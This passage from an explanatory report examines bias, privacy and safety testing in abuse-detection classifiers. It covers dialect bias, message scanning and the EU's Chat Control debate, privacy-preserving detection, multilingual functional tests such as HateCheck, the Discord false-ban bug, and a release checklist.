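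Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, may not solve the problem either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how models continue a text written in AAE, not whether they flag it. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal values as it runs, improved the match with the dialect about twice as much as the best alternative. The alternatives included prompting and a light form of fine-tuning. It is unknown whether steering would also reduce false accusations of abuse.

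### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends on what caused the gap between groups. If annotators misread a dialect, relabelling corrects the cause, while constraints and adversarial training leave the wrong labels in place. If the labels are right but a word appears mostly in abusive text, adding counter-examples takes little work and is worth trying first. A specialist classifier suits a platform that can't retrain its main system, and a revised prompt suits one that uses a language model, provided the platform first tests the prompt on each group.

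With any of these remedies, a platform must still decide how many extra missed posts are acceptable. Suppose the specialist's results on the hate-only data held for a million AAE posts, of which 1% were hateful. False positives would fall from about 34,700 to 7,900, and missed hateful posts would rise from about 5,200 to 8,000. The platform would restore roughly ten harmless posts for each additional hateful one it left up. If 10% of the posts were hateful, it would restore fewer than one harmless post for each additional hateful one.

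## Protecting users' privacy

Reducing bias requires data about what people wrote, which dialect they speak and often who they are. Few of those people know that anyone collected it. A filter in daily use raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it has to process the contents of every message it judges.

### Posts as research data

Most abuse datasets consist of posts that researchers copied from public websites without asking the people who wrote them. Asking a million people is impractical, and researchers often argue that a public post is like a published text. But someone who wrote for a few dozen followers may not want to be permanently recorded in a dataset as an author or target of toxic language.

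Surveys suggest that users expect more privacy protection than they get. Fiesler and Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few had known that researchers could use their tweets, and most thought that researchers should ask first, although their answers depended on who was doing the study and what it was about. In a British survey of 564 users by Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017), about four in five expected to be asked for consent before their tweets were published, and more than nine in ten expected anonymity. Neither survey used a random sample, so the percentages are rough.

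Researchers can't guarantee anonymity if they quote a post, because a search engine may find the original. In *Don't quote me*, Ayers and colleagues (2018) reviewed health studies based on Twitter and found that 72% quoted at least one tweet, and that searching for the quoted words led to the author 84% of the time. If a paper quoted the woman's post about the bus without her name, a hostile reader could still find her account. Paraphrasing prevents this if the researcher checks that a search for the new wording doesn't return the original post. A paraphrase is less useful to a linguist, who may need the exact words.

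Users may also delete posts after researchers have collected them. Sharing only post IDs and labels gives users some control, because nobody can download a post once it has been deleted, but it also causes the dataset to shrink, as described earlier. It does not remove copies that other teams have already made, or affect classifiers already trained on the post. Since Twitter ended free academic access, a team without money may also be unable to use a list of IDs. One compromise is to keep the text on a controlled server, give access to researchers who sign an agreement, and regularly remove posts that their authors have deleted.

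### Guessed attributes and fairness audits

Researchers often add information that users never gave, such as gender guessed from a first name, location from a profile, or race from dialect. Wrong guesses misdescribe people, but correct ones can do more harm. For example, a dataset that marks users as probably gay could endanger people in countries that punish homosexuality. Guesses are also subject to EU data protection rules, which give extra protection to data about race, political opinions and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this extra protection covers data that reveal such facts only indirectly.

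But a platform that knows nothing about its users' groups can't find out whether its filter treats them equally. Guessing also distorts the result. Take the earlier example of a filter that wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in African American English (AAE) and 5% of others. Suppose software sorts the authors into two groups, and 80% of the posts in each group really belong there. The auditor would measure:

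- posts attributed to AAE speakers: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%
- other posts: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3. Dividing by 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) restores the original gap only if the sorting mistakes are unrelated to the flagging. They are probably related, because dialect software most easily recognises posts with many AAE features, which filters are also most likely to flag. If so, the audit could exaggerate the gap.

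Asking users their race is more accurate, but it leaves the company with a list of their answers. If the two groups are equally large, the survey software can swap a random one in five answers before storing them, so that no single record proves anyone's race. The auditor, who knows how many answers were swapped, can still recover the gap between the groups with the same arithmetic. This correction multiplies random error by 1 ÷ 0.6, so the audit needs about 2.8 times as many posts for the same precision.

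Meta described another solution in 2021. An outside survey company asks users about race, software splits each encrypted answer between several institutions, and those institutions jointly calculate totals for each group. Meta learns the error rates but not any individual's answer. A fairness audit needs only group totals, so privacy concerns don't justify skipping an audit that is carefully designed to protect individual answers.

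### Public posts, private messages and AI conversations

The woman on the bus could post her sentence publicly, send it to a friend, or type it into an AI assistant and ask what to do. Scanning it would intrude on her privacy to a different degree in each case.

| | Who can read it without any scanning | What scanning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public post | Anyone | Speed and scale, and the possibility of a profile built from years of posts |
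| Private message | The sender and recipients, and the provider unless the message is end-to-end encrypted | A third party judging a conversation between people who chose each other |
| AI conversation | The user and, in most cases, the company that runs the assistant | A judgement about the user, based on what may be a private confession |

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the provider can't read the messages it carries.

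Moderating public posts may protect privacy more than it threatens it. Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent, usually to invite harassment. Kiritchenko and colleagues give the example of Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had to leave home during the GamerGate harassment campaign after someone posted Quinn's address on Twitter. A classifier trained on insults would miss such a post because an address contains no insult. Software can easily find addresses and phone numbers by their format, but the format doesn't show whether they belong to a business or to someone in hiding. Platforms therefore depend on the person exposed to report the post quickly, and removing it after two days may be too late.

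User reports can also work for private messages. When a WhatsApp user reports a chat, the app sends the most recent messages to the company's reviewers, even though the chat is end-to-end encrypted. The recipient was entitled to read those messages and chose to pass them on, so nobody has to scan everyone else's chats. Reporting works well for harassment, because the target usually wants help. It fails when both sides want secrecy, such as when two adults exchange images of child abuse. It also fails when a child does not realise that an adult is grooming them, which means trying to win their trust in order to abuse them. These cases are the main argument for scanning private messages.

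### How scanning works

In server-side scanning, the provider checks messages as they pass through its computers, so it must be able to read them. In client-side scanning, software on the user's own device checks each message before encrypting and sending it. The encryption stays intact, but the conversation is no longer confidential if the software reports what it finds.

Both methods can look for known or new material. To find known images, a provider computes a hash, a digital signature from which nobody can rebuild the picture, and compares it with a database of hashes of verified abuse images. Some hashes, such as MD5, change completely if a single pixel changes. Others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still match after resizing and small edits but occasionally produce false matches. New images aren't in the database, so a classifier must estimate whether they show abuse. To detect grooming,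 software looks for patterns in text or behaviour, such as a large age difference between the two people.

Several people may see a flagged item. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) currently permits such scanning in the EU. It requires a person to confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation. It does not require this for matches with known images, so a false match could reach the police before anyone at the company has looked at it. Companies may store the data for up to 12 months.

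Companies send many of these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes them to the police. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists more than 2.6 million reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the fourth quarter of 2025. More than 2 million concerned shared photos and videos, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. One image can produce many reports as people share it again, so these figures are not counts of offenders or victims.

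### Apple's attempt at a compromise

In August 2021 Apple proposed a form of client-side scanning meant to reveal as little as possible. It applied to photos that users were uploading to Apple's cloud storage, and worked in four steps:

1. The phone computed a hash of each photo and compared it with a disguised list of hashes of known abuse images.
2. It attached an encrypted voucher to the photo. Neither the phone nor its owner could tell whether there had been a match.
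3. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.
4. An employee would then check the images and, if they showed abuse, report the account to NCMEC.

The threshold of 30 matches was meant to prevent false accusations. Suppose one harmless photo in a million matches by accident and a user has 100,000 photos. The chance of at least one false match is nearly 10%, but the chance of 30 is practically zero. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had made harmless-looking images that produced chosen hashes, and someone could send a victim enough of them to reach the threshold.

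Critics objected more strongly that a government could demand the addition of political images to the disguised list, which users couldn't check. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview of the European debate, cites a 2021 paper in which security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

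Whether Apple's plan was good for privacy depends on the alternative. It would have revealed far less to Apple than other companies already learned by scanning every photo on their servers, but more than encrypted storage that nobody scans. Critics feared above all that once phones could scan photos on their way to the cloud, governments would require them to scan messages too.

### A billion messages a day

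Suppose people send a billion messages a day through a service, and 1,000 of them are illegal. Suppose also that the scanner catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal ones, which is far better than most of the abuse classifiers described earlier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent messages | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |

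Because illegal messages are so rare, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged messages is illegal. If each flagged message took 30 seconds to review, the company would need about 1,040 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's private messages. For half of the flagged messages to be illegal, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in ten million.

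Matching known images may come close to that. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) covers the first version of the EU's permission. It shows that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child abuse material, or 2.7 per million. If that number includes every match, the false positive rate was at most 2.7 per million, at least 370 times lower than in the example.

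The error figures in the same report look reassuring but measure different things:

| Company | Error ratio, 2024 | What the company divided |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected (10), by all hash matches (1,834) |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal (1,800), by items acted on (1.5 million) |
| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action, by all such cases |
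| Microsoft | None given | – |

Google's and Yubo's figures are the share of flags that turned out to be wrong. Meta's figure includes only mistakes that users successfully appealed, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after wrongly losing an account. None of these figures is a false positive rate, which would require the number of innocent messages scanned.

Yubo's 13% is much lower than the 99.9% in the example. Yubo is a social app popular with teenagers, where grooming is presumably more common than on a general messaging service, and Yubo may also use a high threshold. The example therefore shows the risk of scanning everyone's messages for something very rare, but it does not predict how every scanner will perform. A government that wants to extend scanning to new images or grooming should first publish the false positive rate and the expected number of innocent people whose messages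 a stranger will read.

### The EU's temporary permission

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps. Companies may not scan messages for child abuse without an exception. The first exception, introduced in 2021, expired on 3 April 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had wanted to extend it unchanged for two years. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, Parliament voted by 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, on condition that scanning was targeted and excluded encrypted messages. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail with legal vacuum expected* (2026) reported in March that talks between the Council and Parliament had collapsed.

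The gap lasted until late July, when Regulation 2026/1881 restored the permission until 3 April 2028. Companies may choose to scan, but only for child sexual abuse, so the regulation does not let them search private chats for insults or hate speech. It does not apply to audio, or to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend this exclusion to client-side scanning, which takes place before encryption.

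The permission is on weaker legal ground than it may seem. It lifts the ban in the ePrivacy Directive, but a company also needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, examined the possible bases in the EDPS's *Opinion 7/2026* (2026):

- A legal obligation is ruled out because the scanning is voluntary.
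- Protecting someone's vital interests is doubtful because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a social network can't use it for processing that is purely preventive.
- A company's legitimate interests are also doubtful, since the same judgment held that collecting evidence for the police is not normally a commercial company's interest.
- A task in the public interest would fit best, but a law has to assign the task to companies.

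The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advised lawmakers to specify a legal ground for the processing, but the regulation they adopted in July states that it provides none. The EDPS also recommended scanning only a defined subset of communications to prevent "general and indiscriminate monitoring". The regulation requires scanning to be proportionate and strictly necessary, but it does not oblige companies to limit scanning to such a subset. A court challenge therefore seems to have a reasonable chance of success.

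### The proposed permanent rules

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation against child abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones through client-side scanning. Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023, and the governments dropped it in 2025. The three institutions have been negotiating since December 2025. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes the remaining conflict, drawing on a leaked German diplomatic cable.

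| | Parliament | National governments |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages | Those of specific users, with a judge's approval | Anyone's, at the company's discretion |
| What to look for | Known material | At least nine governments want known and new material and grooming; others want less |
| Encrypted messages | Explicitly protected | Ireland, which chairs the talks, has proposed dropping the explicit protection |

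*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* describes encrypted content as provisionally excluded in late November. A newer Irish proposal leaked on 1 December. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German Bar Association fears that it would open the way to voluntary client-side scanning. Negotiators had planned a final round for 8 December and had not reached an agreement as of 5 December. If they fail, the temporary permission still runs until April 2028.

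Child-protection bodies argue that inaction endangers children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants permanent permission to detect every form of abuse, including grooming, which a system restricted to known images would miss. Before the April gap, Europol's director warned that investigations would suffer, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported. Reports to NCMEC of grooming connected with the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, though part of that rise may be due to a 2024 US law that requires companies to report such cases.

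Privacy bodies answer that voluntary scanning is still mass surveillance. The German Bar Association would allow searches only for known material, on concrete suspicion and by order of a judge. It also wants protection for messages between lawyers and clients. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. In 2024 the EDPS pointed to high error rates in detecting new images and grooming, and to the risk of flagging pictures that people had made and shared by consent.

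The two sides disagree partly because the evidence is poor. The Commission found that many governments had supplied their statistics late, incompletely or not at all, so nobody can calculate how many children the scanning has helped to rescue. The available evidence supports matching known images more strongly than classifying private text. It does not settle whether a company should need grounds to suspect someone before it looks for a match, because that depends on how much confidentiality people who have done nothing wrong should have.

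### When AI companies call the police

A conversation with an AI assistant isn't an exchange between two people, so the ePrivacy rules on messages probably don't cover it. What happens to a worrying conversation depends largely on the company's own terms. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its systems send conversations about harming others to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may inform the police. At that time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

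In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in a case that showed how difficult it is to choose a threshold for alerting the police. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 because of conversations about violence. Staff had considered alerting the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk.

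A lower threshold might have led the police to visit the shooter. It would also lead them to visit novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and victims describing what someone did to them, and some of these people would stop confiding in the assistant. One terrible case shows the harm a missed report can do, but not how many innocent people a lower threshold would expose. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many conversations reviewers read, how many they refer and how many referrals prove justified. The woman who asks an assistant about the man on the bus cannot know whether an angry sentence about him would lead a stranger to read the rest of her conversation.

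### Detecting abuse without reading the text

Cryptography and distributed training can reduce what a company learns. In federated learning, a phone trains a copy of the classifier on its own messages and sends back only the changes to the model. The server then combines the copies:

new model = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × model from phone k

Here nₖ is the number of examples on phone k and n is the total, so a phone with twice as many examples counts twice as much. The messages never leave the phones, but the changes can reveal them. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker could reconstruct training images and text from such changes. Companies can add random noise to the changes, which makes the classifier less accurate, or combine them under encryption so that the server learns only the sum. Someone also has to label the examples. Few users will want to mark their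 own messages as abusive, and a malicious user could mislabel them.

Federated learning protects data during training. Secure multi-party computation can protect a message while a classifier judges it, by letting several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. The basic trick is to split each number into random shares. Suppose the numbers 7 and 5 come from a private message, and all sums start again from 0 at 101:

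| | First computer | Second computer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 62 | 46 | 108 → 7 |
| Shares of 5 | 90 | 16 | 106 → 5 |
| Each computer adds its shares | 152 → 51 | 62 | 113 → 12 |

Neither computer can recover the original numbers, but together they compute the correct total of 12. They can also multiply numbers, but this requires them to exchange disguised values and use random numbers prepared in advance.

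In *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Reich and colleagues (2019) used this approach to detect hate speech against women and immigrants. The sender's device holds the words of the message, and the company holds the classifier. The two sides secretly test which of the classifier's words appear in the message, then calculate the score from the shares. Beyond the result, the company learns nothing about the text and the sender learns nothing about the classifier. Accuracy was the same as without the encryption. However, the classifiers were simple ones based on which words were present, and running a large language model this way would take far more computing and communication.

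The security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol. A dishonest sender could submit a harmless text for checking and then send a different one. Someone who can test many messages and see the results could also learn which wording gets past the filter.

Secrecy also does not make the classifier more accurate. In the example of a billion messages, it would still wrongly flag about a million a day. If the company opens each flagged message for review, the people whose messages were wrongly flagged lose the privacy that the encryption was meant to give them.

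## Testing for safety before and after release

A classifier's mistakes do harm even when the platform protects users' messages well. Safety here means limiting the expected harm from both false positives and false negatives, while security means resistance to manipulation. Kiritchenko and colleagues take three tasks from reliability engineering: preventing failures, detecting those that still occur, and fixing them. Tests before release help prevent failures, while detection and repair continue for as long as the system runs.

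### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Expected harm depends on how many mistakes of each kind a system makes and how bad each one is:

expected harm = false positives × average harm of each + false negatives × average harm of each

In the earlier example, the filter produced 100 false positives and 50 false negatives on 10,000 posts, an accuracy of 98.5%. A second filter with 20 false positives and 130 false negatives would be equally accurate. Suppose the platform hides flagged posts, a wrongly hidden post does one unit of harm, and a missed abusive post does five. The first filter then causes 350 units of harm and the second 670. If the platform instead bans the author of every flagged post, and a wrongful ban does ten units of harm, the totals are 1,250 and 850, so the second filter is safer when flagged posts lead to bans.

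Researchers have also repeatedly deceived trained classifiers on purpose, so good results on ordinary posts do not establish security.

### HateCheck

Functional tests show which kinds of post a system gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for English hate speech. They first interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at non-governmental organisations in Britain, Germany and the United States. Several interviewees complained that systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. From the interviews and earlier research, the team listed 59 candidate abilities, then kept those they could test with a short text and a clear right answer. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

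Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". The team made most of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five trained annotators checked each of 3,901 sentences. The team dropped 22 sentences because fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. It also dropped all other sentences from the same templates, which left 3,728.

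They tried the tests on four models. Two were copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, that had been trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. The other two were commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences each model classified correctly.

| Type of sentence | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
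| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless: negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

The models could classify harmless swearing correctly, but they mostly misclassified harmless uses of slurs. Even their low scores for reclaimed slurs overstate their ability. The 81 sentences in that test use five words, and all 15 that SiftNinja classified correctly contain the same one, a common insult for women. Perspective flagged nearly all sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

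The last two rows show that overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of posts. About 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, and on the full set Perspective was right 77% of the time and SiftNinja 33%. If only 1% were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, Perspective would be right 49% of the time and SiftNinja 86%, even though SiftNinja misses 91% of the hate. HateCheck's sentences are deliberately difficult, so both services would make fewer mistakes on ordinary posts, but a ranking based on accuracy can still reverse in the same way.

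Newer language models do much better in English. All four that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 had a balanced accuracy above 95% on sentences from HateCheck. Some of that improvement may come from the models having been trained on the sentences, which have been public for years. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing a test shows only that one particular weakness did not appear. HateCheck has no conversations, no recent slang and no sentences quite like the woman's post about the bus, which reports abuse without condemning it as HateCheck's examples do.

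### Functional tests in other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin. Native speakers wrote the 36,582 sentences, adapting idioms and insults instead of translating them word for word. The suite leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalent, so it can't detect when models misclassify them, which is one of the most serious failures in English.

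A multilingual model trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese had an F1 of 85% on held-out Spanish posts, but only 70% on the Spanish functional tests. Its lowest scores on the functional tests were 58% in Hindi and 59% in Arabic. In Arabic, it correctly classified only 10% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, compared with 61% in Polish.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to help choose the groups, so the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam cover people living with HIV. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, had an F1 of 89% in Indonesian, 83% in Tagalog and 80% in Thai. Pangea, an open multilingual model, scored 54% in Tagalog.

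Ng and colleagues then trained nine open models further on labelled local data. This raised one model's F1 in Tagalog from 58% to 74% but lowered another's in Indonesian from 67% to 56%. The models still handled counter-speech and negation poorly, as models tested in English had in 2020. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests in every language after such training, including those in which the model already did well.

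### Five systems against native speakers

An F1 score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared five openly available systems with native speakers in English and the ten languages of *Multilingual HateCheck*. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a large version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and another guard model, PolyGuard.

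Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both flag harmless speech and miss abuse because they judge a message by its words and not by what it does. They therefore tested whether each system could distinguish implicit hate from harmless sentences that look like hate, such as denials, quotations and, in English, reclaimed slurs.

They measured this with AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. The native speakers had labelled the same sentences when the suites were built, and their benchmark score is balanced accuracy. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no decisions, so the scores can be compared directly. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because AUC ignores the mistakes that a badly chosen threshold would add.

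| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

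Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points on a 100-point scale. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the annotators themselves had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

#### Better models, wider gaps

More capable models performed much better in most languages. Across nine of them, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large version and PolyGuard, but AUC barely changed in Arabic and Hindi. The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

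The large Qwen3Guard missed more implicit hate in Arabic than the small one (63% against 50%). Across all eleven languages, the share it missed ranged from 9% in English to 77% in Hindi. With test sets of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of about 24 points, so the observed gap of 69 points is far too large to be due to chance.

PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, compared with less than 6% in the nine better-served languages. Its developers had trained it on both Arabic and Hindi, so adding a language to the training data does not guarantee good results in that language.

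These results are strong evidence that averages can mislead, but weaker evidence about why the systems scored as they did. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems judge mostly by words, but a system that lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise an implied insult would produce similar scores. The guard models were also designed for a different task, judging requests to AI assistants under a broad safety policy. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so a few unusual ones could affect its result.

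All three researchers have an interest in the argument because of their ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin and Harding are founders and executives of the company, and Kingston advises it. They disclose this, tested none of the company's products, and published their code and the outputs of the systems they tested. Their proposal that software should look for harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, remains untested across languages because no suitable test sets exist.

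#### Myanmar and Ethiopia

None of these eleven languages is among the world's worst served. Sabadin and colleagues cite two cases in which speakers of the worst-served languages faced violence. Facebook commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy BSR, which concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023, Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation had failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms had amplified such posts.

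Both cases show why a platform shouldn't take a low number of flags as a sign of peace in a language its software can barely process. They don't establish how much violence a better classifier would have prevented, because staffing and recommendation algorithms also mattered. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that reviewers who speak these languages check posts the software can't classify confidently, and that companies report error rates for each language in their risk assessments.

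### New kinds of abuse

Even a system that passes every test in every language can fail when a new kind of abuse appears, as pre-pandemic classifiers did with implicit anti-Asian abuse. To find such gaps without a large new test set, Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted a method from image recognition that measures whether a classifier treats a given concept as a sign of abuse. For each concept, such as implicit anti-Asian abuse, it works as follows:

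1. Collect 100 examples of the concept. The classifier turns each one into a list of numbers.
2. Pick five examples at random and average their numbers. The average gives a direction that represents the concept.
3. Take 2,000 random tweets, shift each tweet's numbers slightly in that direction, and count the share whose abuse score rises.
4. Repeat with 1,000 random sets of five, and average the shares.

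A result near 1 means the classifier links the concept to abuse. Two classifiers trained on older data scored 0.92 and 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse, but both scored 0 for implicit abuse from a dataset about prejudice against East Asians. They also scored 0 for harmless tweets about COVID-19, where 0 is correct, so a person has to decide which concepts should count as abuse.

The same method can help choose new training examples. Nejadgholi and colleagues combined each candidate tweet with two openly abusive ones and recalculated the score. If the score stayed near 1, the tweet was probably explicit abuse, which the classifier could already recognise. Tweets that lowered the score were more likely to be useful for training, so the researchers ranked 16,000 tweets this way and added the lowest-scoring 3,000 to a classifier's Wikipedia training data. The table compares this with adding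 the tweets the classifier was least confident about.

| Tweets added | AUC on new abuse | F1 on new abuse | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 27% | 82% |
| 3,000 least explicit | 0.81 | 61% | 82% |
| 4,000 least confident | 0.69 | 54% | 79% |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 58% | 78% |

Adding only well-chosen examples worked better than adding every example, and it did not harm performance on the old data. The reported result is probably a little too good, because the team picked 3,000 as the best of six sizes using the same tweets they used to report the result. In practice, someone also has to notice the new abuse and find the first 100 examples, and the people it targets are likely to see it before the developers do.

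A system that reads written rules and past decisions can adapt without retraining, but its developers still have to check that it has improved. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two such models, Jev and Laya, by giving them similar past cases. The cases generally helped Jev, but they often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. A platform that counted only the new abuse it caught after such an update could mistake extra flagging for improvement.

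### Monitoring and rollback

Language keeps changing after release, so a platform has to keep testing. It can have people label a new random sample of posts in each language every month, and watch for sudden changes in how many posts the system flags or how many decisions reviewers reverse. When something goes wrong, the platform needs to roll back to the last version that worked and undo the faulty version's decisions. It can undo them only if it has recorded which version made each decision.

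Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had to undo about 8,400 mistaken bans in July 2026. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material and sometimes finds a false match. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), the system was supposed to pause the user's uploads while an employee reviewed the image. A bug caused it to ban the account instead and stopped the ban from ending automatically.

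*Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Discord suspended users over harmless images, including chessboards and screenshots of the game Minecraft. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended their account over supposed child sexual abuse material. The bans began in May, but Discord noticed the problem only after about 200 people lost their accounts in one weekend. It admitted that it should have noticed sooner. Discord said it had restored every account, but users disputed this in a note added to its statement on X.

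Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected fewer than one in 20,000 of them, and no overall accuracy figure would have revealed it. Counting the accounts that remain banned after a reviewer has cleared them could have revealed it. That count should always be zero, so even one such account should raise an alarm. Better image matching would have reduced the number of victims, but the serious harm came from what the system did after a match, so tests have to cover the whole process, from the first flag to the restored account.

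### A release checklist

The numbers below are examples. A platform should set its own before it sees any results, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results. A system must meet every condition of a test to pass it.

| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Live posts | In a random sample of flagged posts, at least 90% break the rules, and estimated recall is no lower than the current system's |
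| Functional tests | At least 90% of cases are correct in each test separately, including reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and reported abuse |
| Languages and dialects | With at least 200 harmless and 200 abusive cases for each, neither error rate is 10 or more points above the average of the others |
| Native speakers | In each language, balanced accuracy is not reliably below that of individual native speakers on the same cases |
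| New abuse | On 200 abusive posts from the past three months, recall is within 10 points of recall on older posts |
| Confidence | In each language, at least 90% of the decisions made with 90% confidence or more are correct |
| Security | Independent testers find no serious weakness that remains unfixed |
| Enforcement | Of 300 harmless test items that the system flags, none leads to a ban before review, and all return once a reviewer clears them |
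| Rollback | In a drill, staff restore the previous version within an hour and reverse all the test decisions |

Sample size limits what these tests can detect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that testing about 200 cases per language gives an 80% chance of detecting a language with a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. Detecting a 15% error rate takes about 800 cases per language. If 300 enforcement tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, but a 1% rate across a million flagged items would still mean 10,000 failures. The confidence test matters wherever a platform uses a model's confidence to decide which posts a person reviews. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence did not consistently match how often it was right.

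The comparison with native speakers is the hardest condition to meet. The five systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested would have failed it in nearly every language. A platform could still use such a system to flag posts for a reviewer, but the results don't justify letting the system remove posts on its own.

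## Deciding what machines may do alone and what people must review

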